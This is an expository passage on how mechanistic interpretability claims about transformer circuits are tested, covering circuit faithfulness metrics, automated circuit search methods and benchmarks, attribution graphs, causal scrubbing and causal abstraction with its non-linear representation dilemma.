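Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. Let *N* be the whole network and *C* the circuit. To measure *F*(*C*), the circuit's average logit difference, they replaced the output of every head outside *C* with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names, computed separately for each template. They did the same for heads in *C* at token positions where the circuit does not include them. The whole network has *F*(*N*) = 3.56 and prefers the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

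Circuit faithfulness requires that the circuit perform about as well as the network:

$$|F(N) - F(C)| \text{ is small.}$$

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full network's, so the circuit keeps 87% of it. This means most of the preference does not depend on information that varies between sentences and passes through heads outside the circuit. But faithfulness doesn't show that every head in the circuit is needed, since the whole network is perfectly faithful too. A circuit can also be faithful with only one of two redundant branches. Mean ablation preserves whatever is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, so a circuit can be faithful without the heads that supply that information.

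For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the negative, backup and fuzzy heads. Its performance came within 0.1 of the network's, closer than the full circuit's. If faithfulness were the only criterion, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation.

Completeness is the criterion meant to catch missing parts. It requires the circuit and the network to respond alike to damage. For every set of heads *K* in the circuit,

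$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(N \setminus K)| \text{ should be small,}$$

where the backslash means "without". In the earlier OR case, a circuit with only one of the two branches fails this test, because removing that branch disables the circuit but not the network.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible. The full circuit did well on the first two tests, and the naive circuit did badly. On the third test, both had large differences. The full circuit's largest was 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference (it is a coincidence that this matches the faithfulness score). Completeness must hold for every subset, so one such failure means the circuit is incomplete. The subsets that produced the large differences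 mix heads from several classes, so it is unclear what is missing.

Minimality is meant to exclude passengers. For every head *v* in the circuit there must be some set *K* of other heads for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large.}$$

The set *K* is needed because heads can be redundant. A backup head may contribute nothing until the name movers are removed. Without the S-inhibition heads, for example, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24, and restoring head 8.10 alone raises it to 1.01. Head 8.10 therefore scores 0.77, or 22% of the network's logit difference.

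Every head in the circuit scored at least 1%. That threshold is low, especially since researchers may pick whichever *K* gives the highest score. Backup head 11.9 barely meets it, with a change from 0.41 to 0.45. Because the score is an absolute value, it also counts harmful effects. Name mover 9.6 passes because removing it, after the other two name movers, *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. A head that passes has an effect in some damaged version of the circuit, but it may not help with the task in the intact network.

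### Automated search

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated part of it in 2023 with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the logits, testing every edge in turn. It replaces the edge's signal with the one from a corrupted run and measures how far the network's output moves from the original, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the change is below a chosen threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. The edges left uncorrupted at the end are the circuit.

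ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests edges. If two branches are redundant, corrupting the first does no harm, so ACDC drops it. The second is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tested them in the opposite order, it would keep the first instead. ACDC is also slow, because it needs a separate run for each edge.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the gradient estimate from attribution patching to edges. The score of the edge from node *u* to node *v* is

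$$(a'_u - a_u)\cdot \nabla_{v} M,$$

where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of *u* in the clean and corrupted runs, *M* is the output measure, and $\nabla_v M$ is its gradient with respect to the input of *v*. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for every edge. The circuit then consists of the highest-scoring edges.

A gradient can be zero even if a component matters. Suppose the output measure is equal to an activation *x* up to a maximum of 1, and *x* is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting *x* lowers the measure from 1 to 0. But near *x* = 3 the measure is flat, so the gradient is zero and so is the score. A variant of EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) deals with this by averaging the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through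 Circuit Discovery*, give the score as

$$(a'_u - a_u)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v} M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right),$$

where *x* and *x′* now stand for the clean and corrupted token vectors. In the example, five steps evaluate the gradient at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. It is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. With more steps, it approaches the true effect of −1.

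A third approach learns a mask. It gives each edge a weight and trains these weights to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the original.

The size of the circuit that each of these methods produces depends on a threshold. Lasy and colleagues keep the smallest circuit they can find with a faithfulness of at least 85%, and *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same cut-off, which is only a convention, for circuits in four models. Since the search stops when it reaches this score, the score isn't independent evidence for the circuit unless researchers measure it again on new prompts.

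### Comparing the search methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare such methods on equal terms. Its circuit track has four tasks: the name task, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Not every model can do every task, so the benchmark leaves out some combinations.

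The benchmark defines faithfulness as a ratio,

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(N) - F(\varnothing)},$$

where ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the ablated network and 1 if it has the same logit difference as the full one. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes, finding the parts that help with a task and reproducing what the network does, including its errors. They therefore use two scores. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share *k* of the edges, these are

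$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR measures how well a circuit performs, so higher is better. CMD measures how far the circuit's behaviour is from the full network's, so 0 is best. The benchmark estimates both from several circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

Gradient scores and learned masks did best in the original comparison. The table shows some of the later scores on hidden test sets, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The first column is for a small network trained to contain a known circuit for the name task. It gives the AUROC for telling that circuit's edges from the network's other edges.

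| Method | Known circuit, AUROC | Names, Qwen, CMD | Easy science, Llama, CMD | Names, Gemma, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| EAP, corrupted input | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 1.29 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 3.20 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.74 | – |

Integrated gradients help a lot on the name task, but not on every task. The version with steps between inputs has some of the best CMD and CPR scores, but it is the worst of the four gradient methods at finding the edges of the known circuit. This last result comes from only one small network, but it is a reason not to treat good behavioural scores as proof that a method finds the right parts.

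A CPR of 3.20 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits favour the right name about three times as strongly as the network does, so a high CPR can mean that the circuits match the network poorly. Both integrals also weight all sizes equally, so circuits with at most 5% of the edges account for only a twentieth of each score, even though these are usually the circuits that researchers want to explain.

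Three teams also submitted eight new methods to the shared task. One method averaged the scores from several existing methods and had a CPR of 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG between inputs. Another discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the training sentences. It matched or beat EAP-IG on CMD in many cases but did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama (0.45 against 0.14). Arad and colleagues suggest that discarding unstable edges may act as regularisation.

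### How the ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues' score of 87% depends on how they tested the circuit. They ablated nodes rather than edges, replaced the ablated activations with mean values, and counted a head as part of the circuit only at certain token positions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed these choices and measured the same circuit again. They also compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

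Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Miller and colleagues consider edge ablation at specific token positions the closest match to what Wang and colleagues claimed, and it gave a median well over 100%. This means the circuit alone gives the right name a larger advantage than the whole network does, so the edges it leaves out must, on balance, reduce that advantage. Replacing activations with values from a single corrupted sentence gave lower scores than using the mean, although for edges the difference could have been due to chance. Ablating every token position outside the circuit's heads, without distinguishing positions inside them, also lowered the scores.

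The score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first. Some sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the network's own logit difference is close to zero, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. So the circuit matches the network well on average, but not on many individual sentences.

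One of their examples shows that this isn't just measurement error. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". One edge in it carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit if it is tested by setting it to zero, which destroys this information, but not if its signal is replaced with one from another input, which changes nothing. Three search algorithms, including ACDC, had seemed to make mistakes on this network because the reference circuit was based on zero ablation, while the algorithms replaced signals with ones from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit based on the same kind of replacement, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

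The choice of ablation is therefore part of the claim. Zero ablation is appropriate if we want the circuit for the name task to include the parts that make GPT-2 small output a name, but mean ablation is better if we only want the parts that choose between Mary and John. Joshi and colleagues similarly read a circuit result as the effect of one chosen ablation on the tested prompts, not as proof that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

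This problem also affects circuits that algorithms find. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested EAP and two variants of it on the name task in GPT-2 small. All three circuits fully restored the behaviour in a patching test, but they scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. They contained only 60% to 67% of the heads in a reference set based on the known circuit.

Even under a fixed ablation, faithfulness usually ranks circuits correctly but not always, so choosing the most faithful of several circuits can mean discarding a better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same search method in different runs. When the ablation used values from other inputs, the more faithful circuit scored worse on a separate quality measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. EAP-IG had the highest rate.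 On a set of networks with known circuits, the rates were lower, from 2.5% to 16.2%, and EAP-IG had the lowest.

### Altered prompts

A circuit's scores apply to the kind of prompts that researchers used to find and test it. Wang and colleagues used what they knew about the circuit for the name task to design harder prompts. Since the circuit detects repeated names, they repeated both names by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. If the model follows the rule "output the name that is not the subject", its preference should not change. If it follows the other rule, "remove every repeated name", it should have no preference between the two names.

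GPT-2 small did neither. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the network rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. Adding an extra mention of John instead of Mary did not have this effect, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. The result supports the claim that the network relies on repetition, because the circuit led to a correct prediction about new text. However, when Mary was repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover.

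Some circuits transfer in one role but not in another. Lasy and colleagues studied how GPT-Neo-125M reproduces training text word for word. Starting from 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model had memorised perfectly, they used EAP-IG to find circuits with at most 5% of the edges, some for the point where memorised text begins and others for its continuation. Circuits that could start memorised text could also continue it, but those for continuing it could not start it. Circuits that prevented memorised text also worked on computer code, emails and general web text, while circuits that induced it depended more on the kind of text. A claim that a circuit "transfers" therefore needs to specify the intervention as well as the new prompts.

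*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits for the name task carry over to variants of it. One circuit, found on ordinary sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The circuit had only 5% of the edges and hardly worked on the sentences it was found on, so its lower score on the variant is weak evidence of a failure to transfer. Transfer studies are most informative when the circuit scores high on its original sentences.

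### Circuits in a replacement model

Each head or MLP layer in a circuit may do several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used learned features as nodes instead. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what MLP layers compute. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model.

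They use this to build an attribution graph for a single prompt. They run the original network on the prompt, save its attention weights and normalisation divisors, and keep these fixed in the replacement model. At each layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the original MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token vectors and error terms, plus a constant. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

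$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of *s* on this prompt and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect on *t*'s input of one unit of that activity, added up over all the direct routes between them. Ameisen and colleagues then remove nodes and edges with little influence on the output and group related features by hand.

Error terms stand for the part of the computation that the transcoder failed to capture, so they have edges leading out but none leading in. If much of the influence on the answer comes from error terms, the graph leaves much of the answer unexplained. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. This would be a serious omission in the name task, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend.

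A companion paper from Anthropic, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. This figure is their own judgement rather than a measured score, and the cases they describe in detail are successes.

With the error terms included, the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's on the chosen prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the output in the same way. For example, if two properties nearly always occur together in the training text, the original might use one while a transcoder feature responds to the other. To test a graph, researchers have to suppress or strengthen a feature's direction in the original network and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues test some of their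 graphs this way.

### Language models as explainers

Automated search finds components but doesn't explain what they do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can provide these explanations. An agent receives a circuit and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each component, it examines the activations, proposes a role, and writes and runs code to test the proposal with interventions. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again.

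The test set has 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. Researchers trained these networks to follow known programs, such as computing the share of tokens so far that match a given token, so each component's correct role is known. For each component, the agent chooses one of five general roles and writes a description. Two language models grade the description, and the lower grade counts. The agent must also work out what task the whole circuit performs.

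| Model | General role correct | Description score | Task correct | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The scores for general roles overstate how well the models did, because 72 of the 163 components have the same role and always choosing it would score 44%. The description scores are a stricter measure, and the best model averaged only 0.59 out of 1 on them. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. More of their failures came when checking those proposals, through incomplete tests, code that didn't run, or proposals left unresolved.

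Khan and colleagues left the name task out of the test set because a model may have learned the answer in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5 describes the circuit in GPT-2 small, including its name movers and S-inhibition heads, and refers to published work on it. GPT-5 wrongly credits that work to Anthropic, but Wang and colleagues did it at Redwood Research.

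The agents also did fairly well on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partly. But other researchers had described this circuit in 2025, so the explanations may have come partly from the agents' training data rather than from their experiments.

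## Testing a stated algorithm: causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Wang and colleagues gave each head in the name-task circuit a role, but faithfulness, completeness and minimality test only whether the circuit contains the right heads. Swapping the descriptions of the name movers and the induction heads would not change any of the three scores. To test the roles, a researcher has to write down what each part of the network represents and how the parts combine, then work out which changes to the activations should alter the output and which should not.

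We can read every weight and activation in a network, so in one sense we already know exactly how it produces its output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that this knowledge doesn't help people understand the principles behind the network's behaviour. A short algorithm about names and repetitions would be easier to understand, but it could be a plausible story unrelated to what happens inside the network. They therefore want a mathematical definition of when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a complicated network. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction each provide a format for writing down the algorithm and a way to test it against the network.

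### A hypothesis as two graphs and a map

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. A causal scrubbing hypothesis has three parts: a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the proposed algorithm, and a map that matches each node of the algorithm to a node of the network. If two nodes of the algorithm are connected, the matching nodes of the network must be connected too.

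The map does not translate activations into values, so a researcher can propose that a head's output represents whether a name occurs twice without knowing which vectors stand for "yes". The test checks only a weaker consequence of the proposal, that the head's outputs on two sentences should be interchangeable if a name occurs twice in each.

Their small example is a network that receives three numbers. Components A, B and C all read the numbers and pass their results to component D, which determines the output. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether at least one of them is. The third number and component C don't matter. Suppose the input under test, called the reference, is (5, 6, 7), with the right answer "true". Scrubbing works backwards from the output:

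1. On the reference, at least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, D's output on any other input with this property would do just as well, so draw one at random, say (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), the first number passes and the second fails. For A, draw any input whose first number is greater than 3, say (6, 1, 2). For B, draw any input whose second number is at most 3, say (1, 2, 9). For C, draw any input at all.
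3. A is supposed to use only the first number, so give it the 6 and take its other two numbers from a random input. Do the same for B with the 2.
4. Compute A, B and C from these numbers and D from their outputs, and compare the network's answer with "true", the right answer for the reference.

If the hypothesis is correct, the network should still answer "true", even though it has received none of the reference's numbers. A single run may use a different input for every route through the network. This makes the test strict, because it breaks every correlation between the parts except those the hypothesis mentions. It can also make the test slow, since a network with many connections has many routes.

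Chan and colleagues replace activations outside the hypothesis with activations from a random input, rather than with zero or the mean. When researchers say that a part doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network would work without it. Chan and colleagues add that zeroing a part can trigger self-repair, which makes a part the network uses look irrelevant. Using an activation from another input can avoid this.

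### Testing an account of balanced brackets

A scrubbed network's score is usually its loss, here minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer, averaged over many scrubbed runs. To put losses on a common scale, Chan and colleagues use the share of loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when each input receives the network's answer to some other random input. A hypothesis that leaves the loss unchanged scores 100%, and one that does no better than shuffling scores 0%.

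They applied this to a small transformer, with three layers of two heads each, that decides whether a string of up to 40 round brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones (the counting test) and if, counting from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones (the order test). Based on earlier work, they believed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carried out the counting test and head 2.1 the order test. They ran 2,000 scrubbed inputs for each version of the hypothesis.

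| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads count, one checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The counting heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same as the 93% version, plus how the order head combines positions | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
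| Both additions together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled answers) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The broad division of labour therefore held up well, while the detailed account left more of the behaviour unexplained. The first version's score alone would not have suggested the improvement made in the second. "Has equal numbers of brackets" and "has equal numbers and starts with an opening bracket" usually agree on these strings, so confusing them lowers the score only slightly. A hypothesis can therefore score well even if it gets a feature slightly wrong, just as a probe can be accurate by reading a correlate.

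The score can also change little when the hypothesis omits a component. In the detailed account, the counting heads depend on head 0.0, an early head that computes the proportion of opening brackets. When the researchers randomised head 0.0's output to the counting heads, the share recovered fell only from 88% to 84%.

The baseline makes the 72% figure look better than it is, so the figure doesn't show that we understand 72% of the mechanism. The network is nearly certain of every answer, so shuffling its answers produces many confident mistakes and a very high loss. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57. The full hypothesis has a loss of 1.22, more than twice as high. Its accuracy is better, at 82% against 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so the scrubbed network still distinguishes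 many strings but is too confident when it is wrong. *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges in an appendix that the percentage has little meaning as a fraction and recommends using it only to compare hypotheses.

Chan and colleagues also tested the usual account of induction heads in a two-layer language model without MLP layers. They found that where these heads attend depends on information from several sources, not only on the token before each position.

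### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Because the score is an average, improvements on some inputs can cancel out damage on others. Suppose a network adds up several digits and a final number that is either −1 or 1, with equal probability. It makes a systematic mistake, so every total is 2 too high and its average error is 2. Someone proposes, wrongly, that the network ignores the final number. Scrubbing then replaces the final number with one from a random input:

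| Final number in the reference | Replacement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average error is still 2 and the wrong hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. This cancellation is possible only if the original network makes errors, because a network with zero loss on every input can't improve on any of them. It is therefore a smaller worry for the almost perfect bracket network than for language models.

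Comparing losses input by input would reveal the difference in this example, since half the errors change. But *Causal scrubbing* argues for comparing averages because a network's behaviour may include noise that nobody needs to explain. A test that required every loss to stay the same would reject a good explanation of why the network usually succeeds if it didn't reproduce that noise. The right comparison depends on whether a researcher wants to explain the network's average performance or its individual answers.

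A hypothesis can also pass because it claims too little. The hypothesis that the whole network matters permits no swaps that could change the answer, so it always recovers 100%. A very detailed hypothesis can have the same problem if almost no two inputs in the dataset agree on all the details. A node in the algorithm's graph also doesn't specify how the network computes its value, so a hypothesis with a single node for "the sorted list" fits every sorting method. To claim a particular method, a researcher has to give its intermediate steps their own nodes.

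Chan and colleagues also let researchers rewrite the network's graph in any form that computes the same function, which they call one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach. Rewriting is useful because it lets researchers test hypotheses about directions. For example, they can split a head's output into the part along a proposed direction and the remainder, then scrub only the remainder. But they can also replace part of the network with a lookup table, and a hypothesis about the table would reveal nothing about the network's own steps.

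These cases are less damaging if we treat scrubbing as a way to work out what a hypothesis predicts. Chan and colleagues similarly describe their aim as looking at "the predictions made by hypotheses", and say that passing the test does not guarantee a good hypothesis. A hypothesis predicts that performance will survive all the swaps it permits, so it is wrong or incomplete if performance falls. Otherwise, one demanding prediction has come true, but others may still fail.

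Researchers can then look for the permitted swaps that increase the error most. In the addition example, they could replace the final number only when it is −1, and always with 1. The hypothesis also permits this, but the average error rises from 2 to 3. Chan and colleagues found that they needed something like this adversarial check to avoid endorsing false hypotheses.

### Matching states and interventions

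Scrubbing makes only those swaps that should leave the output unchanged. Causal abstraction also covers changes that should alter it. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, in which each variable has a rule for computing its value from the others, and it relates the two models through two maps:

- The state map, τ, takes a complete set of the network's activations and returns the value of every variable in the algorithm.
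- The intervention map, ω, takes a change made to the network and returns the corresponding change to the algorithm.

The algorithm is a correct abstraction if, for every input *x* and every intervention *I* that the claim covers,

$$\tau\big(N(x, I)\big) = A\big(x, \omega(I)\big).$$

Here *N*(*x*, *I*) stands for all the network's activations after the intervention, and *A* stands for all the values in the algorithm. We can change the network, run it and translate the resulting activations into values in the algorithm. We can also translate the change, make it in the algorithm and run that. Both procedures must give the same values. This is the consistency that Méloux and colleagues require of an explanation, extended to interventions.

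In the simplest version of causal abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own neurons. This is too restrictive if the network stores variables as directions, because two directions can involve the same neurons, and an ordinary intervention that overwrites a neuron's value then disturbs both. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a broader class of interventions, which modify the rule that computes an activation rather than replacing that rule. Under certain conditions, such a change is equivalent to overwriting one variable in a new set of coordinates. This lets them describe activation patching, path patching, circuit analysis, erasure, sparse autoencoders and steering in the same mathematical terms.

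### Interchange interventions

Researchers rarely know the state map needed to check the definition directly, so they use interchange interventions. These set a variable in the algorithm, and the corresponding part of the network, to the values they take on a second input.

Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by first computing *s* = *a* + *b* and then outputting *s* + *c*, and that it stores *s* in a particular set of activations. Under this algorithm, *s* is 3 on the base input (1, 2, 3) and 9 on the source input (4, 5, 6). If we run the algorithm on the base input but set *s* to 9, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. To test the claim, we run the network on the source input, copy those activations into its run on the base input, and check whether it outputs 12.

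Other outputs can reveal what the activations contain instead. But 12 isn't conclusive, as a second source input shows:

| What the activations supply to the output | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| The first number | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two | 12 | 15 |
| The total | 15 | 18 |

With the first source, a network that stores *b* + *c* also outputs 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. The second source distinguishes the two possibilities. An interchange test can distinguish only algorithms that give different outputs on the chosen pairs of inputs, so the rule for drawing these pairs (the intervention distribution) is part of the claim.

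The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of *n* such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\hat{y}_N^{(i)} = y_A^{(i)}\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_N$ is the network's most likely output after the intervention, $y_A$ is the algorithm's output, and the bold **1** is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

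Interchange tests can detect a mistake that scrubbing misses. Scrubbing never tests whether a component can change the output, so a researcher can list an unused component as important and the hypothesis will still pass. In an interchange test, copying in that component's activation would leave the answer at 6 when the algorithm predicts 12.

An accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what the accuracy would be for a component the network doesn't use. In the name task, suppose the variable is whether the repeated name came first or second, the network solves the task perfectly, and half the source sentences have the same value as the base. Copying an activation that the network ignores would leave its answer unchanged, and that answer would be right in half the tests. An accuracy of 50% would therefore be no evidence for the claim.

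Even an IIA of 100% does not show that the definition above is met, because IIA compares only final outputs. If an algorithm includes an extra step that never affects its answer, the test cannot show whether the network also takes that step.

### Searching for the right directions

To run an interchange test, researchers need to know where the network stores the variable. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other researchers developed in earlier work, finds the location by optimisation. The researcher chooses a layer and the number of dimensions to use. The method then learns a rotation *W* of the activation space and swaps only the chosen coordinates:

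$$h' = W^{\top}\big(m \odot W h_{\text{source}} + (1-m) \odot W h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The vector *m* has a 1 for each swapped coordinate and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying by $W^{\top}$ rotates the result back. Swapping a single coordinate is the same as patching along a direction. Training adjusts only *W*, keeping the network's weights fixed, to make the network give a high probability to the algorithm's answer after each swap. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs.

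Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated one of the method's original experiments. The network was a three-layer MLP that receives four items, each made up of four numbers. It has to answer "true" if the first two items are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is. All the trained networks were right more than 99% of the time. Sutter and colleagues compared three algorithms, each of which solves the task:

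- Check both pairs for equality, then compare the two results.
- Check only the first pair as a separate step, then do everything else at once.
- Copy the first item, then do everything else at once.

With a rotation, the first two algorithms matched the network's earlier layers much better than its third layer. The network may therefore represent the two equality results as separate variables early on and merge them later. The third algorithm stayed near 50% in every layer. The method can therefore support one correct algorithm over another, and one location over another, which a test of inputs and outputs cannot do.

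However, these conclusions depend on the rotation. A search that optimises directions for their effect on the output can find the kind of misleading direction that Makelov and colleagues described. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the network may store the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate.

### When the map can be anything

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Any reversible map of a layer's activations would do, and a more flexible one could find variables that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues proved that this freedom makes the definition nearly empty. Their theorem has five premises:

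1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for all finite texts.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues show that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights if we ignore rounding.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that leads to it. This can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice.
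4. The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

So for any algorithm that solves the task, there are reversible maps under which the algorithm matches the network on every interchange intervention.

The addition example shows roughly why. By the second premise, no other input produces the same activation as (1, 2, 3). A flexible enough map can therefore identify the input from its activation and encode the first sum, 3, in one group of coordinates and the remaining information in another. An interchange then replaces the 3 with 9. The reverse map must turn this combination into an activation, and by the third premise, some activation leads to the output 12. The space of activations is continuous and the inputs are only countable, so there are enough activations for all the combinations. Because the map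 supplies the first sum, the network passes every test even if it never computes that sum itself.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so Sutter and colleagues rely on experiments for random ones. They replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network of up to ten layers and trained it in the same way. In the equality task, the first two algorithms matched the trained network almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. With the most complex map, they reached an IIA of over 80% even on networks with random weights.

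They also tested the name task on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names ("A and B ... A gave to" or "A and B ... B gave to"). With the non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It also matched, less closely, the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task. An IIA of 100% under such a map does not show that the network runs the algorithm, since untrained networks reach it without preferring the right name.

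The theory supports the claim that any algorithm can match any network more strongly than these experiments do. The algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small, because other tests suggested that the first item could be recovered from the activations.

### Restricting the map, or pricing it

One response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues accept that the theorem then no longer applies. In their experiments, the largest Pythia model began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the first step. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance on the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training, so the linear test could distinguish a network that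 had learned the task from one that hadn't.

But restricting the search to linear representations makes linearity an assumption of the claim. A researcher who uses this restriction can conclude that the network has a linearly stored variable that behaves like the algorithm's, or that the search did not find one. If the network stores the variable non-linearly, the linear test will miss it. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that report such variables. They use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between a test that misses these variables and a test that accepts almost any algorithm. They also note that linear searches on random networks have sometimes scored above chance, so linearity is not a complete safeguard.

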